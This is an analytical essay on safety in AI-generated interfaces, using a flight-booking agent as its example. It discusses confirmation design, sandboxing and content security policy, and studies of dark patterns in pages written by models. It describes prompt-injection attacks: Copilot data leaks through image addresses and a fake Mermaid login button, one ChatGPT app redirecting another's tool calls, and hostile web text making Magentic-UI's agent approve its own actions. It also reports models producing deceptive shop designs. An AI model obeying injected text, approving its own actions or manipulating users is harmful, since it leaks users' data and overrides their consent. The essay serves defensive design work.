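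Adding a generated confirmation box gives only limited protection. If the model has confused a hold with a booking, it will probably repeat the mistake in the box, which might ask, "Hold this fare until tomorrow?" The traveller presses "Yes" and the same handler buys the ticket. The model could also have written code that calls the tool before the box opens.

Such a confirmation box catches the traveller's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong Tuesday. But a recorded "Yes" shows only that the traveller agreed to the words in the box. It is good evidence that they consented to the change only if those words come from the request that will run.

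### Confirming the real request

Until the traveller confirms, the page and the agent only need to look things up, so the host can withhold every tool that changes something. Under this rule, pressing "Hold fare" would make the host stop and ask for confirmation. GenUI-Harness limits its agent to read-only tools while it prepares the form, but the agent can make changes as soon as the form comes back, and the customer never sees the final tool call.

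Read-only access adds no approvals, because the host can allow look-ups without prompting the user. But the agent can't reserve anything while the traveller is deciding, because even a free hold changes the airline's records. Another customer may buy the last cheap seat in that time.

The host can then draw the confirmation itself, using the values in the pending tool call and the current price from the airline:

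```
Change booking K7R2QM?

New flight:        Tuesday, 18:10
Fare difference:   $80
Seat 14C:          $40
Charge to card:    $120 now
Refund:            none

[Pay $120 and change flight]   [Go back]
```

Someone who only wanted to hold the fare is likely to notice that they are about to pay $120. The confirmation box also shows the paid seat and the choice of card. To make the confirmation binding, the host would send the $120 price with the request, and the airline would refuse to charge more.

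The Model Context Protocol (2025) proposal for MCP Apps allows hosts to require explicit approval for tool calls that start from an interface, but doesn't oblige them to. Even if a host does require it, a box reading "Allow change_booking?" would count as approval while telling the traveller almost nothing. To make the box informative, developers may have to translate flight and seat codes into readable text for each tool, and the airline has to supply the price and refund terms.

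For payments, OpenAI recommends a link to the seller's own checkout page, where people have already built and tested the final step. Plugins can currently sell only physical goods unless OpenAI has enabled another category, so an airline would need OpenAI's permission to sell tickets.

Confirmations also lose their value if people see too many of them. Suppose one flight change in 50 would go wrong, and each change takes seven tool calls, six to look up information and one to alter the booking. A host that shows a confirmation box for every call would show 350 boxes for each faulty change. If it shows a box only for the alteration, the number falls to 50, but 49 of those would contain nothing wrong, and people will probably start approving them without reading.

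Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an earlier attempt to ask only when it matters. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which agents browse the web, run code and handle files for a user. Its developers sort each type of action into one of three groups:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling. It runs without approval.
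- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model judges whether the user needs to approve it.

Changing a flight mostly involves clicking buttons, so the protection here would depend heavily on a model's judgement. Users can also set the system to ask them about every action.

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour, with tasks that included ordering a pizza. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to the shopping cart. Two preferred more approvals than were needed, so they wouldn't miss an important decision. Three found it excessive to have to approve a change of plan they had requested themselves. Four wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting, which in the flight change might be "yes, but not that seat".

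One participant in the study noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study didn't measure how often people approved something without reading it.

The agent also must not be able to confirm its own actions. When Mozannar and colleagues turned off Magentic-UI's protections, hostile text on a web page could get the agent to log into Magentic-UI's interface and approve its own actions.

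### Limiting what a press can do

Narrow permissions limit the damage when someone approves the wrong thing. For the flight change, the host could allow one change to the outbound flight on booking K7R2QM, for at most $150, within the next 15 minutes. A faulty page could still select the wrong Tuesday departure, but it couldn't move the return flight or buy a $900 ticket.

A service can also control who calls its tools. By default, both the page and the model can call a tool. According to *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*, the documentation for the nanohub-mcp software library, hosts reject a page's call to any tool the server hasn't made available to pages. If the airline made `change_booking` available only to the model, the faulty "Hold fare" button wouldn't work, and the traveller's request would have to go through the agent. The agent might remember that the traveller wanted a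 hold, but it might also fill in a missing value.

Developers have to build limits this precise, and an airline system that grants access only to a whole account can't enforce them. Asking the traveller to set the limits would add another approval, and some people will allow everything to stop the questions.

Repeated presses are easier to deal with. The page could disable its button after the first press, but the model that wrote the page may have left this out, so it is safer for the host to handle repeats. nanohub-mcp describes a host that merges identical calls while the first is still running and reuses the result for about five seconds. It presents this as a way to limit traffic, but the same method would also catch a double click. A traveller who waits half a minute, sees no reply and presses again would still send a second request.

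A more dependable method is to give each confirmation a unique number:

```
confirmation 5821  ->  airline changes the flight and charges $120
confirmation 5821  ->  airline returns the first result, charges nothing
```

This requires no effort from the traveller and no extra approval. The airline has to store the numbers and check them before it charges anyone. The host also has to reuse the number when the traveller retries, because the airline would treat a new number as a new purchase.

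### Undo and logs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both explicit confirmation and a way to undo irreversible actions such as sending an email. To let a user truly undo a flight change, the airline would have to hold the Friday seat for, say, ten minutes. Otherwise, an "Undo" button can only request a second flight change, which may have its own fare difference, and the host should label the button as a request for another change.

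Where undo works reliably, the host can ask for fewer confirmations. It could let the traveller switch between free seats without asking them to confirm, because they can switch back. The confirmation box would then appear only at payment, when they have more reason to read it.

A log helps the traveller and the airline find out what happened after a mistake, though it can't prevent one. MCP Apps makes logging fairly easy because all messages between the page and the host pass through a channel that the host can log. Those messages would show that the traveller pressed something and that the page requested `change_booking`, but not the button's label, so the purchase would look deliberate. The host should therefore also save the page, the confirmation text, any values the agent added and the airline's reply.

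Logging needs no approvals, but it takes storage and creates another copy of the traveller's plans and payment choices that somebody has to protect. Long records are also hard to read. Even though Magentic-UI folded its task histories into steps, many participants found them overwhelming and asked for visual aids. For a flight change, a short receipt would probably be enough, with the full log available if needed.

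### Looking for mistakes before acting

An agent can also check its own action before taking it. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that agents usually look for the wrong evidence. If someone asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended, it may confirm the amount and the guest list but miss a message in which one guest cancelled, so every check passes even though the action is wrong.

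The BlackSwan method interrupts an agent whenever it proposes an action that would change something. The model states what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong before gathering any new evidence. It investigates each suspicion using what it already knows and, if necessary, further read-only look-ups. If it confirms any suspicion, it withholds the action and drafts another. For the "Hold fare" button, one suspicion might be that `change_booking` charges the card immediately when the traveller asked for a hold.

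The researchers tested BlackSwan on AppWorld, a set of nine simulated applications in which an agent carries out written requests. The table shows the percentage of tasks that passed every test when the model, Qwen3.5-27B, reasoned before acting.

| Check before each change | 168 standard tasks | 417 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 58.4% |
| Looks for evidence that the action is right (ACCORD) | 79.4% | 63.5% |
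| Looks for evidence that the action is wrong (BlackSwan) | 88.3% | 84.7% |

Oh and colleagues had to rebuild ACCORD, the rival method, from its published description. ACCORD's developers reported 69.8% on the harder tasks, still about 15 points below BlackSwan. In WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent clicks buttons such as "Buy Now", BlackSwan raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%.

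In a version of the harder test without the extra reasoning, agents that wrote down their suspicions before checking completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 72.7% when they formed suspicions while checking.

The gain was smaller with a stronger model. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 77.5% of the harder tasks without a check and 83.5% with BlackSwan. With the other three models, agents using BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as unchecked agents and used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computing. BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. A traveller wouldn't have to approve anything extra but would have to wait while the agent looked things up and sometimes started again.

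With BlackSwan, agents still failed to make 16.1 required changes per 100 harder tasks, down from 24.9 with ACCORD. These omissions are hard to catch because an agent can't check an action it never proposed. In failed tasks, BlackSwan rejected the final action only 20.7% of the time.

None of these tests used a generated interface. The agent compared its actions with a written request. A check on a generated button would also need its label and whatever else the traveller saw. If the button calls the tool directly, the host would have to run the check, because the agent wouldn't see the call before it took effect.

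The method also can't settle a truly ambiguous request. For example, the agent can't look up whether an aisle seat is worth $40 to this traveller. Oh and colleagues warn that the agent may keep raising the same suspicion about one proposal after another, and suggest treating this as a sign that it should ask the user.

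## Whether generated code can be contained

A "Hold fare" button that buys a ticket is bad if the model made it by mistake, and worse if someone intended it. Before a model writes a page for the traveller, it may read web pages, emails and notes in booking records. Strangers can place text in any of these so that the model treats it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

This works because a model receives the user's request, its developers' rules and the material it has looked up as one long run of text. Training teaches it to give some parts more weight, but nothing strictly separates information from commands. Suppose the traveller asks whether Tuesday's flight is often late, and the agent opens a forum where someone has hidden a sentence meant for AI agents. In a chat, that sentence might lead to a bad answer, but on a generated page it could also change a label, a preselected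 seat or the code behind a button. If the traveller then asks for a revision, the model rewrites the page with the hidden sentence still in the conversation.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes an attacker who posed as an ordinary customer and put an instruction in a support ticket. An agent followed the instruction and copied secret tokens, which work like passwords for programs, into the ticket conversation, where the attacker could read them.

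*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that 92.3% of the tools it examined passed outside data to the model without removing or neutralising anything dangerous. It recommends that a tool return only an identifier, a count or a status when the task needs nothing more, and that it keep any outside text separate and labelled with its source. For example, an airline's tool could return departure times and prices but leave out free-text notes.

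Filters and better training also help, but they only make attacks less likely to succeed. If a model ignores hostile instructions 99 times in 100, and a forum post containing them reaches 10,000 agents, about 100 agents will follow them. Hosts therefore also need to limit what a page can do when the model that wrote it has been fooled. The three main harms to prevent are leaks of private data, screens that pass for ones the user trusts, and tool calls the user didn't want.

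### Frames and origins

A browser separates web pages by origin, which is roughly the first part of a page's address, such as `https://chat.example`. Code from one origin can't read what a page from another origin displays or has stored. Hosts rely on this rule to contain pages they didn't write.

ChatGPT and Claude put each outside page in a frame within another frame. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Two Iframes*, explains why simpler arrangements fail. If ChatGPT put the page's HTML in an ordinary frame, the page would share ChatGPT's origin. ChatGPT's security rules would block the page's scripts, and if OpenAI relaxed those rules, the scripts could read data that ChatGPT keeps in the browser. Sandboxing the frame can remove its origin, but then the page can't store data. Loading the page from its developer's server gives it a separate origin, but OpenAI would have to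 keep a list of every developer's address.

The solution is an outer frame that loads a small program from a domain reserved for apps, where each app has its own subdomain. That program puts the app's HTML into the inner frame. One app can't read another app's stored data or ChatGPT's own data. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* shows how to compute an app's subdomain on Claude from its server's address. The same server always gets the same subdomain.

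A stable subdomain suits an app that people use for months, but it may suit generated pages less well. If a model writes all of a server's pages and they share a subdomain, a page influenced by hostile text could read what an earlier page stored. Giving each generated page a new origin would prevent this, but the user's settings would not carry over from one page to the next.

*SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), the specification for MCP Apps, requires web-based hosts to run the sandbox on a different origin from their own. The sandbox must allow the page to run scripts and keep its own origin. These two permissions are safe together only because the origins differ; if they matched, the page could remove its own sandbox.

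A flaw in 5ire, a program that connects models to MCP tools, shows why hosts need such a boundary. 5ire displayed untrusted HTML without sanitising it. According to the security vendor PointGuard AI, scripts in that HTML could run inside 5ire, reach privileged functions and run commands on the user's computer. 5ire's developers released a patch, and nobody has confirmed an attack that used the flaw.

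A frame protects the host's data, but not the data that the host gives to the page. The flight form needs the traveller's booking record, so another safeguard has to stop the form from sending that record elsewhere.

### A list of permitted addresses

A content security policy is a list of browser rules for what a page may load and which addresses it may contact. If an app declares no addresses, SEP-1865 requires the host to apply a default policy of six lines. In these lines, `'self'` means the page's own origin, `'unsafe-inline'` allows code written directly in the page, and `data:` allows files embedded in it.

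| Line of the policy | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| `default-src 'none'` | Anything the other lines don't cover, such as fonts and further frames |
| `script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline'` | Scripts from other addresses |
| `style-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline'` | Style sheets from other addresses |
| `img-src 'self' data:` | Pictures from other addresses |
| `media-src 'self' data:` | Sound and video from other addresses |
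| `connect-src 'none'` | Requests that the page's scripts make in the background |

The line about pictures matters because the browser loads a picture by sending the picture's address to a server, and that address could contain the traveller's booking number. The line about scripts offers limited protection because it lets the page's own code run, including code that subtracts the wrong fare or requests the wrong tool.

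The flight form can work under this policy because the host delivers the flight data and receives the traveller's choices. Google's research pages would not work unless the host permitted the Google server that supplies their pictures.

When an app needs outside addresses, its developers declare them, and the host must block all others. OpenAI tells developers to keep each list as narrow as possible, and its reviewers compare the list with what the interface does. Mistakes in the list can break an app. Barthelet reports that developers sometimes discovered missing addresses only after launch, because ChatGPT's developer mode used to leave the restriction off. A model writing a page in twenty seconds would also need a list of the addresses it may use.

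Data can leak through a permitted address. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw the security company found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could follow instructions contained in a link. If a user clicked the link, Copilot could search their email and put what it found into a picture's address. A permitted Microsoft service then passed the request for the picture to an outside server. The exposed data could include security codes, meeting details and company files.

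Copilot had a safeguard that turned HTML in its answers into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer had finished streaming, and by then the browser had already requested the picture. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, registered it as CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it. Varonis recommends sanitising the output before the browser displays it, and looking for permitted services that fetch other addresses on request. A host that streams a generated page therefore has to check each piece before showing it.

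An earlier Copilot leak, which the security firm Aim Labs reported in January 2025, followed a similar pattern. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) counts Copilot among a dozen or so products in which hostile text could make a model fetch private data and put it in a link. Willison calls the three conditions behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the leak. A policy mostly removes the way to send data out, and a product could remove the access to private data by having one agent read the forum and another, which never sees the forum's text, handle the booking.

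Neither leak required a generated application. A chat that displays pictures and links can also leak data, so choosing chat for safety helps only if the host restricts pictures and links.

### Screens that look trustworthy

Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that a sandboxed interface "can still display misleading content" and advise hosts to show clearly where it begins and ends. But their specification also lets an app request no visible border, and OpenAI's component library helps outside pages match ChatGPT's style. A frame inside a conversation also usually lacks an address bar, which a suspicious person could check on an ordinary website.

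Models can write imitation login pages. *PhishGen* (2026) compared pages written by models with 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages criminals use to steal passwords. The kits were more complete on average and reproduced brand logos more faithfully, but the models could produce working pages for people with little technical skill. Because people asked for the imitations, the test doesn't show how often hidden text could make a model add a false login form to a page somebody else requested.

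Barring the model from writing code doesn't solve this. Red Hot Cyber reported in October 2025 that a document with hidden instructions had led Copilot to produce a diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. Copilot wrote the diagram in Mermaid, a text format that another program turns into a picture. Clicking the fake button sent email data to the attacker's server. Adam Logue found and reported the flaw, and Microsoft responded by disabling links in generated diagrams, according to CyberMaterial.

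That case counts against the idea that declarative formats are inherently safe, but the repair counts in favour of using them. Microsoft could remove one feature and leave the rest of the diagram format alone. A similar repair would be much harder in HTML and JavaScript because they offer so many ways to make something clickable.

A component catalogue could even make an imitation more convincing. Google promotes A2UI partly by saying that the result always feels native to the host's application. If hostile text led an agent to ask for the traveller's password, the host would draw the question with the same fonts and fields as its own login screen. Leaving password fields out of the catalogue wouldn't prevent this, because an agent can label an ordinary text field "Password". The host could search labels for such words, which is easy in a short declarative message, but an attacker could choose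 a different phrase.

It might work better for the host never to ask for a password or card number inside a generated area, and to tell its users so. This rule protects only people who remember it, but it doesn't depend on recognising each new trick.

### Tool calls from inside a sandbox

Under the default policy, an MCP Apps page can reach the airline's booking system only through the host. The host can check each message's format, which page sent it and whether that page may use the requested tool. A page can call only tools from its own server, so a hotel app can't directly call the airline's. These checks don't establish what the user wanted, so a request from the faulty "Hold fare" button could pass all of them.

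Wang, Jha and Lin (2026), in *Confused ChatGPT*, found an indirect route between apps. ChatGPT's apps run in sandboxed frames, but they can add messages to the conversation, which all connected apps share. This has legitimate uses, such as a language-learning app prompting the model for a review sentence after each vocabulary quiz. But the model also uses those messages to choose its next tool call, and it can call any connected app's tools.

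To test the danger, Wang and colleagues built a malicious app that found tourist attractions and an honest one that found hotels. A user asked the malicious app for viewpoints near Tokyo and received a normal list. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT had the hotel app search in Osaka because of a message the malicious app had added. In another version of the attack, ChatGPT called the hotel app even though the user hadn't asked for hotels.

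Both versions of the attack worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, including GPT 5.5 Thinking, though one model needed different wording. Wang and colleagues don't give a success rate, so it is hard to tell how reliable the attack was. They also used their own unpublished apps, which OpenAI hadn't reviewed. The GPT-6 models came out later and might resist the attack better. GPT 5.5 Thinking did resist hostile text in one other channel, the structured results that tools return.

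Wang and colleagues also found undocumented settings that could hide an app's message from the user and give it priority over the user's own words. Of the 806 app scripts they analysed, none from outside developers used these settings. The researchers reported the settings to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI ruled the report out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which classed prompt injection as model behaviour. The settings were still available in May.

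Turning off app messages would be a crude fix because 75 of the 888 apps in OpenAI's directory at the time used them, and tool results would still enter the conversation. Wang and colleagues suggest first removing the undocumented settings, showing each message with the app's name, and asking the user before one app's message leads to a call to another app. In the longer term, they want each app to have its own context, with the model passing on only what is needed.

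They admit that even this wouldn't be fully secure. An operating system can check who sent a message and where it may go without acting on the contents, but a model has to read a text to judge whether it is safe, and reading it may be enough to mislead the model. They conclude that no known technique removes this risk completely.

The argument is strong for free text but weaker for a form. A flight form can return four values, such as "Tuesday, 18:10, 14C, voucher", and ordinary code can check that each one was among the options. An attacker has little room to hide an instruction in a seat number. A free-text box for "special requests" would bring the problem back. The check also doesn't prove that the traveller chose those values or saw them.

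Google (2026) advises developers of agents that work in its Chrome browser to limit an agent to the web origins that matter for the task, and to assume that a website's tool changes something unless its description clearly states otherwise. This default is cautious, but a hostile site can describe a harmful tool as read-only. For unfamiliar sites, the host shouldn't rely on that description alone when deciding whether to ask for confirmation.

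### Sending data or running code

Supporters of declarative interfaces want to avoid running generated code at all. Google argues that running arbitrary code from a language model may be a significant security risk, and that sandboxed frames are heavy and complicate security boundaries. With A2UI, the host doesn't accept scripts, so a model can't use one to search the page for private data or exploit a flaw in the browser.

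This removes a class of attacks if the host's developers build the components carefully. If a text component treats a flight's name as HTML, a script hidden in that name might run. If a picture component accepts any address, it can leak data as Copilot did. So a catalogue needs a list of permitted addresses, and its components must treat everything from the agent as untrusted.

Salomon and colleagues argue that HTML works everywhere, has the simplest security model and is enough for most uses. They also point out that no single component library works in every host. Supporters of open-ended generation can add that browsers routinely run code from strangers, and that a component catalogue would rule out much of what makes generated applications worth having, such as the drone simulator, which would be hard to build from date pickers and buttons.

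But MCP Apps was designed mainly for pages that exist before the conversation starts. Its specification lets a host inspect a page when the user connects the app, record a fingerprint of its code, and block known harmful pages. If a model writes a new page for each request, the host has nothing to inspect beforehand, and the fingerprint changes every time. The sandbox still works, but the host loses much of the benefit of review. Success with prepared pages would therefore be only partial evidence that pages generated on request are safe.

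The table shows what each defence contributes.

| Defence | Private data sent out | Imitation of a trusted screen | Unwanted tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed frame with its own origin | Protects the host's data, but not data given to the page | No protection, unless the host marks the frame clearly | Makes the page go through the host |
| Content security policy | Blocks most direct sending, but not leaks through permitted services | Blocks logos from other addresses, but not copies in the page | Stops direct contact with outside services, but not calls through the host |
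| Message checks | Can refuse requests for data the page doesn't need | No protection | Block forbidden tools, but not misuse of permitted ones |
| Declarative interface | Removes scripts, but links and pictures still need limits | Limits the design, but false labels remain possible | Removes hidden scripts, but a button can still have the wrong action |
| Confirmation drawn by the host | Helps if it shows what will be sent | Helps if the user can tell it from a copy | Helps if the user reads it |

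No row in the table covers all three harms, and the two sides are often thinking of different applications. A drone simulator needs no private data and no tools, so a strict sandbox leaves an attacker little to gain. Restricting the simulator to a catalogue would remove most of its usefulness for a small improvement in safety. A flight form has the traveller's booking record and can lead to a payment, but it needs only lists, a seat map and a button. It loses little usefulness if restricted to a catalogue, which is probably the better choice here.

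A host can also combine the two. For the traveller with the Tuesday meeting, a model could write a timeline of the departures, and the host could run it in a frame with no network access, no working links and no tools. The host would display the form for changing the booking outside that frame, building it from its catalogue and the airline's data. Hostile text could still make the timeline show an 18:10 flight leaving at 16:10, but the host's form would show 18:10.

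## Who decides what the generated screen shows

Whoever arranges a screen decides which options appear, which comes first, which is already selected and how easy they are to refuse. Those decisions can lead a traveller to spend $40 they didn't mean to, even when the form shows the right departures, runs in a secure sandbox and sends exactly what they submitted. Designers make those decisions once for everybody on an airline's own page, while a model makes them each time a page is generated, under instructions the traveller can't see.

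### Two ways to offer the same seats

Suppose four seats are left on Tuesday's 18:10 flight. The agent could offer them like this:

```
Choose a seat

( ) 27A   window                  free
( ) 22B   middle                  free
( ) 14C   aisle                   $40
( ) 12A   window, extra legroom   $65

[Continue]   [Skip: the airline assigns a free seat]
```

Or it could offer them like this:

```
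Your seat: 14C

(x) 14C   aisle, our pick for you   $40
( ) 12A   window, extra legroom     $65
    More seats (2)

[Keep my seat]   I'll take my chances
```

Both versions offer the same seats at the same prices, and neither contains a false statement. But in the second, a traveller who does nothing pays $40, and finding the free seats takes an extra click. "Keep my seat" suggests the traveller already has a seat to lose, and "I'll take my chances" makes refusing sound reckless.

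The second version is deceptive design, also called a dark pattern, which leads people to choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The first version isn't completely neutral either, since putting the cheapest seats first nudges people towards them. Preselecting 14C might be convenient for a traveller who has paid for an aisle seat on every trip for years. Hiding the free seats is harder to defend, because it raises money only from people who don't find them.

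Small changes like these can have large effects. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, but the subtle ones often went unnoticed.

### Shop pages written by language models

A model may produce such a page without anyone asking it to deceive. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, deal banners and forms for cancelling a membership. Each model wrote each of 15 types of part six times under each of three sets of instructions: one with no stated priority, one with sales goals such as "maximize average order size", and one with rules for usability.

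The models also had to generate explanations of their designs, including what would make the part appear and what a user could do with it. Annotators with a background in interaction design then compared the code and explanations with a published list of deceptive designs. A feature counted as deceptive only if at least two annotators marked it. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

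At least one deceptive feature appeared in 55.8% of the parts, and two or more appeared in 30.6%. All 72 deal banners had one, as did 95.8% of the membership sign-ups, but only 5.6% of the search panels did. Some were plainly bad, such as sign-up windows with no way to close them, carts that didn't let people remove items, and cancellation forms that only offered to pause the membership.

Other cases are more debatable. About a fifth of the 1,061 deceptive features were uses of colour, such as a red button that, according to a model's output, would "create urgency or excitement". Another 114 involved missing information, often the lack of a privacy policy on a form that collected email addresses, though a real shop might link to the policy elsewhere on the page. A stricter definition would lower the 55.8% figure, but probably not enough to be reassuring.

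DeepSeek-V3 produced the lowest share of deceptive parts, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. The instructions mattered more than the model. In a second experiment, the researchers tried three more sets of instructions with DeepSeek and Gemini on six types of part. The table shows the share of parts with a deceptive feature.

| Added to the instructions | 15 types, four models | 6 types, two models |
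|---|---|---|
| Sales goals | 68.3% | Not tested |
| Nothing | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| A request to avoid deceptive design | Not tested | 48.6% |
| Six rules defining deceptive design | Not tested | 45.8% |
| Twelve rules based on human values, such as privacy and informed consent | Not tested | 38.9% |

The increase from sales goals was statistically significant, but the differences in the second experiment were not. The improvement from the human-values rules came entirely from Gemini, which went from 22 deceptive parts out of 36 to 11, while DeepSeek's count stayed at 17. So a company can easily make its generated pages worse by adding a few lines about revenue, but it can't count on human-values rules to improve them.

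Chen, Shen and colleagues compared the models' deceptive features with those of human designers, using data from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites. Social pressure or urgency, such as low-stock messages, accounted for 91.0% of the deceptive features on those sites and 14.0% of those in the models' work. Visual steering and hidden information accounted for 5.6% on the sites and 63.2% in the models' work.

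These percentages describe the kinds of deception, not how common it is. An estimated 11.1% or more of the crawled sites had a dark pattern, but this doesn't mean that models deceive five times as often as people, because the annotators could read why a model had made a button red, while nobody asked the designers of the 11,000 websites for their reasons. Some of the human deception was also more brazen, such as a plug-in for online shops that was advertised as able to "create fake orders of the selected products" to impress visitors.

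Whole pages may be worse than separate parts because they leave more room for persuasion. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop, then revised them twice to win more sales or newsletter subscribers. They used neutral wording, such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". All 20 websites ended up with at least one deceptive design, such as a countdown timer or invented customer reviews. The average was five and the maximum nine. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer throughout the study, and only four participants raised concerns when asked about the social implications.

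The researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to heise's *Generated online stores*, Claude invented testimonials too, while Gemini used such tricks less often but recommended some of them, such as a pop-up for visitors who try to leave.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment with 2026 models. Lin's *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* proposes an audit of current tools but has no results yet. Newer models might behave better, or they might follow sales goals more skilfully.

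The experiments also had the models build parts for a shop, which is a different job from making a seat form for a traveller, so 55.8% isn't an estimate of how often an assistant's seat forms would mislead. But the models had learned from the web, where seat forms are usually designed to sell upgrades, and more than half the shop parts were deceptive even when the instructions didn't mention sales.

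### Manipulation in conversation

Defenders of generated interfaces can reply that agents can manipulate people through chat too. An agent could steer a user toward seat 14C by calling it a lovely quiet aisle seat near the front and saying only that 27A is also available. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology have listed 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots.

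*AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn people about manipulation, includes a scripted trip-planning conversation in which almost exactly this happens. The chatbot describes a favoured option warmly in two or three sentences, calling it "a boutique gem", and gives the alternative one plain sentence.

Shi and colleagues tested how well people notice manipulation in chatbot replies. They showed pairs of replies in 11 situations to 34 people aged 18 to 29. One reply in each pair was manipulative and the other neutral, but participants didn't know that. The researchers asked them whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive, and which reply they preferred.

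| Kind of manipulation | People who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Favouring brands | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed professional | 29 of 34 |
| Padding the answer | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Not disclosing where material came from | 15 of 34 |

The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, but also says that people recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which would be 68%. People would probably recognise fewer in real life, where nobody asks them about manipulation or shows them a neutral reply for comparison. The brand example was also easy to spot, because someone asked which colour of light helps with sleep and the chatbot added products with prices. Fewer people might have noticed the warmer adjectives in *AI Watchdog*.

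People missed manipulation mostly when it looked like ordinary politeness or thoroughness, or when they were focused on getting an answer, much as a traveller focuses on filling in a form.

No experiment has compared the two kinds directly, so it isn't clear which is easier to notice. A preselected seat stays on the screen, where the traveller can see it, change it or photograph it, while a warm tone is spread over several sentences and has no control to reset. But people know that chatbots have a manner of speaking, and may think less about why a form lists one seat first. A missing option is hard to notice in either format. Replacing the seat form with a chat therefore wouldn't remove the problem, and a generated page inside a chat can use both methods.

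### Changes people want but don't request

With a generated interface, the traveller can ask for a different screen, a defence that an airline's page lacks. Asking it to "show all the seats, cheapest first" would turn the second version into the first.

Most people don't ask for changes to a generated screen. The ten people in the first study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* named 332 changes they wanted, but only because someone asked. The largest group, 123 changes, concerned how part of the page behaved, such as letting people enter their own numbers. Others concerned how the page presented information, how dense it was, or whether a part should exist. People had not thought of many of these changes before because the pages looked finished. Some also feared that asking to change one part would make the model redesign everything.

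The researchers then built Ditto, a system that puts small marks on a generated page where the user might want something different. A mark might offer other layouts, show a question, or tint a value the model has assumed so the user can correct it. On the seat form, a tint on 14C could show that the agent had guessed the seat.

Twelve people used Ditto in 36 sessions and acted on 139 of the 330 marks, or 42%. They responded to 50% of the prominent marks and 37% of the quiet ones. Of the 169 preferences that participants rated, 63% formed when they saw the mark rather than beforehand. People also valued many marks they didn't use, because seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked the page as it was.

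The study had no comparison group without marks, so it can't show how much the marks improved the pages. It does show that what people ask for depends on what the screen suggests. When participants expressed a preference through a mark, they chose one of the system's alternatives 79% of the time. This makes marks helpful, but it also gives influence to whoever places them. A company that wanted to sell seat upgrades could include marks for the colours, layout and size of the seat map but leave out one for sorting by price.

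### Learning a person's taste

A system could instead learn what someone likes and apply it without asking each time. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) first measured how much tastes differ by having 20 people compare the same 600 pairs of generated phone screens. On average, two people agreed on 62.4% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They agreed most about forms, at 72%, and much less about login pages and media players, so a flight form may need less personalisation than most screens.

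Their method treats a new user as a mixture of the earlier ones. It begins by giving everybody equal weight, then shows the new user pairs of screens and adjusts the weights after each answer. Suppose there were only two earlier users, A and B. The new user picks a plain seat list over an illustrated one, a choice that A would make with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.4. The new weight of A is

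```
(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67
```

From then on, A's opinions count twice as much as B's in predicting what the new user will like. The system picks each pair to reveal as much as possible about whom the user resembles. Eight pairs take two or three minutes.

The method correctly predicted 62.05% of a person's choices when it had eight of their answers, and 61.12% when it had none and relied only on what the earlier users liked. The person's own answers therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

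The results looked better when 12 new people compared freshly generated screens. Screens that the method picked from 16 candidates won 60.35% of their comparisons. Screens picked by a model that had read the person's description of their taste won 50.9%, and screens made with no personal information won 41.25%. But the sample was small, with everyone aged 25 to 32, and part of the advantage probably came from the general taste of the earlier users.

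### Liking a screen and benefiting from it

These studies measure whether people like their screens. A traveller who likes uncluttered pages might prefer the seat form with two seats hidden. A system that learned from this preference would hide those seats again next time, and the traveller would keep paying $40.

Even when participants in the chat experiment recognised the manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply 18.4% of the time. They did so in 8 of 25 cases of flattery, but only 1 of 31 cases of brand favouritism. People seem more willing to accept flattery than a sales pitch, so a system that learned from their approval would learn to flatter them.

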